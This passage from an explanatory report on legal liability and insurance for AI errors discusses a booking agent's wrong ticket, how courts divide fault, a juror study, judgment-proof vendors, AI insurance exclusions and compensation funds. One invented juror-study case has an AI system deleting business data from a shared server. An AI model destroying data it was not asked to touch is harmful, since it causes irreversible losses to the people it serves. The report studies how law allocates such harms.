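New technical standards could also change the answer. Hong reports that Meta is developing a protocol that would let a company know when an agent is acting for a customer. If the agent also sent the airline its user's instructions, including "refundable only", the airline could no longer claim it didn't know about the mistake when it sold her a non-refundable ticket. Sellers may therefore prefer not to receive such instructions.

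The agent's provider made the error, and the customer can prove it much more easily than a patient can prove a missed bleed, because she needs only her instruction and the receipt. But the provider's terms probably disclaim accuracy and cap its liability, and her loss is purely economic, so neither negligence nor EU product liability is likely to help. English consumer law would help her more, at least if she pays for the agent. It requires the provider to perform services with reasonable care and skill and to supply digital content of satisfactory quality, and the provider can't exclude these rights. She would still have to show that an agent that books the right ticket 999 times in 1,000 falls short of those standards. This would be easier if an advertisement had promised that the agent buys exactly what its users ask for.

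The provider would have a good defense if the agent had shown the user a summary with the words "non-refundable" and she had tapped "approve". She could have caught the error in a second by reading the summary, whereas a radiologist has to find a thin layer of blood on a scan. But she may have stopped reading the summaries after a hundred correct ones.

Few customers would sue over a $450 loss. Suppose the agent makes 10 million bookings a year and gets the fare type wrong in one of every 1,000. If a tenth of the affected customers later cancel, together they lose $450,000. If 2% of those who cancel pursue the provider and win, it pays $9,000, which gives it little reason to fix the problem. The risk of losing customers to a more reliable agent might give it a stronger reason.

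The bank is the least promising defendant. Chase, for instance, makes cardholders responsible for use by "anyone else that you permit to use your account". Disputing the charge as an ordinary billing problem shouldn't work either, because the airline supplied the ticket that the agent ordered. In the UK, a credit card company can be liable along with the seller for purchases over £100, but only if the seller broke the contract or misrepresented something.

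*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. That approval would catch an agent that sent $4,500 instead of $450. It probably wouldn't have caught this error, because a bank's approval screen typically shows the payee and the amount, and both would have looked right.

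## Dividing the loss, and whether anyone can pay it

Winning a claim doesn't guarantee payment. When several parties share the blame, courts have to convert each party's share of fault into a sum of money, and one of them may be unable to pay. The rules differ so much that the same injured person can recover $900,000 in one place and nothing in another.

### From shares of fault to payments

Suppose the patient with the missed bleed has losses of $1 million. A jury finds the vendor 60% at fault, the hospital 30%, and the patient 10%, because she ignored a leaflet telling her to come back if her headache got worse. The vendor has gone out of business and had no insurance.

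The court first reduces the patient's damages to reflect her own fault, which leaves $900,000. Courts in England and Wales and in most American states do this, and American lawyers call it *comparative negligence*. A few states keep the older rule of *contributory negligence*, under which any carelessness by the claimant defeats the claim. (English lawyers use the same name for the rule that only reduces damages.) In *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), a young man in Maryland hung from the crossbar of an unanchored soccer goal, which fell and crushed his face. The jury found both him and the association negligent, so he got nothing, and the state's highest court declined to change the rule.

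Many states use a threshold instead. A claimant in Tennessee gets nothing if her share of the fault reaches 50%, while in Texas she gets nothing only if it exceeds 50%. If she were exactly half to blame for a $1 million loss, she could recover $500,000 in Texas and nothing in Tennessee.

The court then decides what each defendant owes. Under *several liability*, each pays only for its own share, as with the 33% the Florida jury assigned to Tesla. Colorado's new rule on AI discrimination also starts from relative fault. Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the full amount she is owed from any one defendant. English courts generally apply this rule to defendants who caused the same damage, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies it to companies liable under the Directive for the same damage.

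American states often mix the two. In Texas, a defendant is usually liable for the others' shares only if it is more than 50% at fault. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering. For the California rule, the table assumes that $700,000 of the patient's loss is economic. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, divides an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant.

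| Rule | Calculation | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Her 10% defeats the claim | $0 |
| Several liability | The hospital's 30% | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | The hospital is below the threshold | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability for economic losses only | 90% of $700,000 plus 30% of $300,000 | $720,000 |
| Vendor's share divided among the others | $300,000 plus three quarters of $600,000 | $750,000 |
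| Joint and several liability | Everything except her own 10% | $900,000 |

The threshold for defendants is useless to this patient, because the only party above it is the one that can't pay.

A defendant that pays more than its share can claim *contribution* from the others. A hospital that paid $900,000 could claim $600,000 from the vendor, but here it would recover nothing. Even if the vendor had $200,000 left, the hospital would still bear $700,000 of a loss that was 30% its fault.

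Hospitals can reasonably complain about that, but somebody has to bear the $600,000 the vendor can't pay, and the hospital, unlike the patient, chose the vendor. Joint and several liability also gives hospitals a reason to check whether a vendor could pay a judgment. Under several liability, a hospital owes the patient the same amount whether or not its vendor has any money, so it may just buy from the cheapest one.

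Liability thresholds can also make the outcome depend on whether a person or a machine made the error. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold and made it liable for all the damages. If software had done the employee's job, there would have been no employee's share to add, and the jury would have had to decide who was responsible for that 19%.

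### Where jurors put the blame they gave to the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people make that decision. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through an online platform and gave each two of four invented cases. In the first, scammers cloned a woman's voice from her videos to fake her kidnapping. In the second, a man gave a friend with kidney problems a weight-loss plan that an AI system had written. In the third, an editor put an author's unpublished manuscript into an AI system, and the manuscript leaked. In the fourth, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

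In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

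In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their cases. They did so in about 40% of the answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. The company had contributed to the harm only in the first two cases, so people seem to have blamed the AI mostly when there was reason to blame the company too.

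Three participants who judged the manuscript case all first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table applies their second answers to a $1 million loss, with several liability in the last column.

| Second answer (victim / company / user) | Damages if everyone can pay | Damages if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $900,000 | $550,000 |
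| 12% / 47% / 41% | $880,000 | $470,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $750,000 | $300,000 |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before, even though it had deployed the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. One measure assumes that the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer absorbs an employee's. On that assumption, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), including the second participant's. The other measure treats proportional scaling as the neutral response. On that assumption, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), including the third participant's but not the second's.

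The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how jurors see everyone else, because jurors who only scale up the remaining shares haven't changed their minds about anyone. It probably still overstates the effect, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, and some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. Others moved extra blame towards the company, which would offset part of the effect on average awards.

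The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim more money, and few did. Participants who had learned a rule with a threshold crossed it in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 2.3% for the group that had learned rules without one. People who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned money. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and called it a small adjustment. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, citing an assurance to the user that the case had never mentioned.

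Nguyen and colleagues propose that when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a single injury, they should be jointly and severally liable. If the user had no money, the third participant's victim would then recover $750,000 instead of $300,000. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for hazardous waste. They accept that the rule could slow smaller AI companies, and that it would do nothing in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim.

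They also argue that jurors wouldn't blame an innocent company just so the victim could collect from it. The experiment gives some support for this, but couldn't rule out an increase of about seven percentage points in findings against the company under full joint and several liability. Under that rule, a company assigned 1% of the fault is liable for all the damages, so even a small effect could be expensive. The participants decided alone, like the mock jurors in the malpractice experiments. None of the four cases involved a professional using a specialised tool, so the results may not apply to the missed bleed.

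### Vendors with too little to lose

Joint and several liability helps a claimant only if at least one careless party has money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how parties behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *L*. A firm that would have to pay for all the harm chooses *x* to minimise *x + p(x)L*, which is also the cost to society. A firm whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)A* instead, so it spends too little on care.

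Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a product that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. A safeguard costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $100,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the start-up can lose only $2 million, so under strict liability the safeguard would save it an average of just $10,000 a year. It would need $10 million in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

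A negligence rule reduces the problem because a careful firm owes nothing. If the law required the safeguard, buying it would remove all of the start-up's expected liability rather than half, so the safeguard would pay for itself once the start-up had $5 million in assets. Models comparing vendor and user liability leave out this advantage when they assume that everyone can pay. The advantage depends on courts being able to tell whether the vendor took care, which is often hard with AI.

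A start-up like this has little reason to insure voluntarily. Fair insurance against the whole loss would cost $200,000 a year, but without insurance the start-up expects to pay only $20,000 a year, because the victims bear the rest.

Large companies can have the same problem. A company worth $500 billion would have reason to treat an accident that did $2 trillion of harm as if it had done only $500 billion. It could also put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts in England and the United States seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

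### Which policies cover an AI error

Insurance can provide the missing money, but no standard policy covers AI errors as such. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered losses from it if they would have covered the same loss from another cause. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover. A business usually has several policies, each for a particular kind of loss:

| Type of policy | AI error it might cover | Where cover may fail |
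|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | A radiologist relies on software and misses a bleed | Exclusions for outside AI tools |
| General liability | A warehouse robot injures a visitor | Exclusions for professional services and, increasingly, AI |
| Technology errors and omissions | A vendor's software loses a customer money | Exclusions for bodily injury or false outputs |
| Cyber | An AI system exposes customers' data | Errors that don't involve security or data |
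| Directors' and officers' liability | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI | New AI exclusions |

Jones Day (2026) add that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption caused by a failed logistics system. But policies can leave gaps. A vendor whose software injures a patient may have a technology policy that excludes bodily injury and a general liability policy that excludes technology services. The hospital can't fill the gap with technology cover, because that cover is for companies that supply technology to others (Honigman, *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*).

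These gaps also weaken the contracts between vendors and hospitals. If a small vendor's insurer won't cover a claim, the vendor's uncapped indemnity is worth only what the vendor owns. Honigman advises customers to check that a vendor's policy covers AI errors, since a certificate of insurance doesn't prove that it does. Being named as an additional insured on the policy doesn't help either if the policy excludes the loss.

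### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

American insurers have begun to end silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel). The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to policies covering a company's products and completed work.

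Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for products, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses". A chatbot obviously qualifies. An insurer could argue that a bleed detector does too, because it is a trained system and a flag on a scan is a response, even though hospital staff wouldn't call it generative AI. The vendor would reply that the software sorts scans and creates nothing. American courts usually read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, so the vendor might well win, but it would have to pay legal fees to contest the exclusion.

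W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 by excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley wrote the exclusion for policies covering directors and officers, errors and omissions, and people who manage pension funds. It also applies to claims that the policyholder failed to notice content somebody else had made with AI, so a consultant who carelessly relied on a client's AI-written report could lose cover without having used AI.

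Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Insurers often ask regulators to approve a form to have it available. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

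State regulators have rarely rejected insurers' AI exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, reports an analysis of forms that insurers filed between January and April. Regulators had approved just over 41% of the AI exclusions and rejected less than 1%. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites a report with an approval rate above 80%. The two figures may be compatible if many of the filings in the first count were still pending.

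About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in that analysis were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy. This is the cover that a business worried about rare failures most needs. Suppose a hospital's ordinary policy pays the first $1 million of a judgment and its excess policy pays the next $10 million. An AI exclusion in the excess policy would make no difference to small claims, but would leave the hospital to pay $3 million of a $4 million judgment over an AI error.

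Lam defends exclusions, arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a business at all. That is plausible for a narrow exclusion, but AI now has some part in most office work, so a broad exclusion can remove so much cover that what remains is hardly worth buying. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and wants a more nuanced approach. Customers may also push back when they renew their policies.

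Some British insurers have instead stated expressly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But absolute exclusions are also under discussion in London. Hopkins (2026) covered them in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to insurers in the Lloyd's market, along with new wordings and the questions insurers should ask applicants about AI.

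A business can also buy insurance specifically for AI from Munich Re, or from the start-up Armilla in partnership with Lloyd's. These products are new, and Honigman report that few companies have bought them. The policy Armilla launched in 2025 was meant to pay when a system performed worse than expected, for example because its accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. Cover like that wouldn't help a vendor whose software was as accurate as ever but missed one bleed and injured a patient.

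### Why shared failures are hard to price

Insurers make rare losses manageable by pooling many of them. An insurer that covered the 100 hospitals in the earlier contract example, each facing a $4 million judgment about once every 50 years, would pay $8 million a year on average. If the judgments are independent, $28 million is enough to pay all of a single year's claims about 999 times out of 1,000.

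If a bad update instead causes all the judgments at once, about once every 50 years, the average loss is still $8 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $400 million when the judgments arrive. It needs access to $400 million to pay them. If investors charge 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the insurer has to collect about $400,000 from each hospital, compared with about $102,000 when the judgments were independent.

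Shared failures also make it harder to estimate the probability of a judgment. If 100 independent hospitals go ten years without one, the insurer has 1,000 observations and can be 95% confident that the annual risk is below 0.3% per hospital. If the hospitals can only fail together, the insurer has ten observations, and the risk could be as high as 26%. The vendor will also have replaced the software several times in those ten years, so the older observations may not apply to the current version.

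In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) describes how a slightly misadjusted AI vision system in a factory can pass an entire run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims where there would once have been one bad unit. Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking about twenty years ago, and responded with exclusions, followed by a large market in separate cyber policies. AI insurance could develop the same way. But most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn very little from them about how often software will injure patients.

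An insurer can limit its exposure by covering hospitals that use different vendors. This works less well if those vendors all build on the same general-purpose model. The insurer may not know which model a vendor uses, and the vendor can switch models partway through a policy year.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require AI vendors to carry liability insurance, as the American Medical Association wants. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to make policyholders more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if insurers can't.

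The start-up with $2 million illustrates both results. If it must insure against the full $20 million loss and the insurer can check whether it has the safeguard, spending $50,000 on the safeguard cuts a fair premium from $200,000 to $100,000, so buying it is clearly worthwhile. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the safeguard saves the start-up nothing. The start-up then has slightly less reason to buy the safeguard than it would without insurance, when its own $2 million would be at stake.

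LawAI, a research institute, is optimistic about insurers as private regulators. Insurers gain customers by cutting premiums, and once they have sold a policy, they profit from every accident they prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and track how people drive. An insurer of scan-reading software could require tests with planted scans and lower the premium for hospitals that catch the bleeds. An insurer would have much more trouble judging whether a developer had trained a general-purpose agent carefully.

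Compulsory insurance can also drive out firms whose products benefit society. If shared failures make a premium four times the average loss, the start-up would pay about $400,000 a year even with the safeguard. It would close unless it earned more than $450,000 before paying for the premium and the safeguard, although its product would benefit society if it earned anything over $150,000. Shavell notes a similar drawback to requiring every vendor to hold $20 million in assets, which would exclude poor firms as well as careless ones. Compulsory insurance also fails if insurers refuse to sell the cover.

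American nuclear law offers a model for losses too big for one insurer. The operator of each large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators therefore have good reason to care about each other's safety. Leading AI developers could form a similar pool, but there are far fewer of them than reactors, and the pool would be small compared with the worst accidents people worry about.

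### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims without establishing who was at fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers such funds for harm from AI agents and cites the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund would need to verify only that the harm occurred and belonged to a category it covered. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow category, such as unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount.

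Automatic payment from a fund would suit the customer whose agent bought the wrong ticket, since the error is easy to prove. For the missed bleed, the fund would have to decide whether the AI had caused the injury, which would bring back much of the argument it was supposed to avoid. It would also be odd to pay one patient automatically because software missed her bleed but make another sue because a doctor missed hers. New Zealand avoids this disparity by compensating people for injuries from medical treatment generally, without requiring them to prove fault.

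Haykel acknowledges three other difficulties. Nobody has enough data to set the contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out, leaving the fund with the worst risks. And companies that know the fund will pay may become less careful.

The earlier hospital example shows that the way a fund charges hospitals affects whether they have a reason to check the software. A fund that compensated all the extra harm from unchecked software would need to charge $20 a scan, more than the tool saves, so hospitals would rightly stop using it without a check. With the human check the tool is worth using, but hospitals will pay for the check only if it lowers their contribution. If every hospital pays the same $20, a hospital that adds the check spends another $8 and gets no reduction. The fund could use planted scans to find out which hospitals deserve a lower rate.

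A fund can support liability instead of replacing it. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers finance, does much the same for people injured by uninsured drivers. Such a fund would pay the patient the $600,000 that the bankrupt vendor owes, and it would need far less money than one that covered every AI injury. But solvent vendors would pay for insolvent ones, and hospitals would again have little reason to care whether a vendor could pay. Requiring every vendor to carry a modest amount of insurance would reduce both problems, since the fund would then pay only for losses above that amount.
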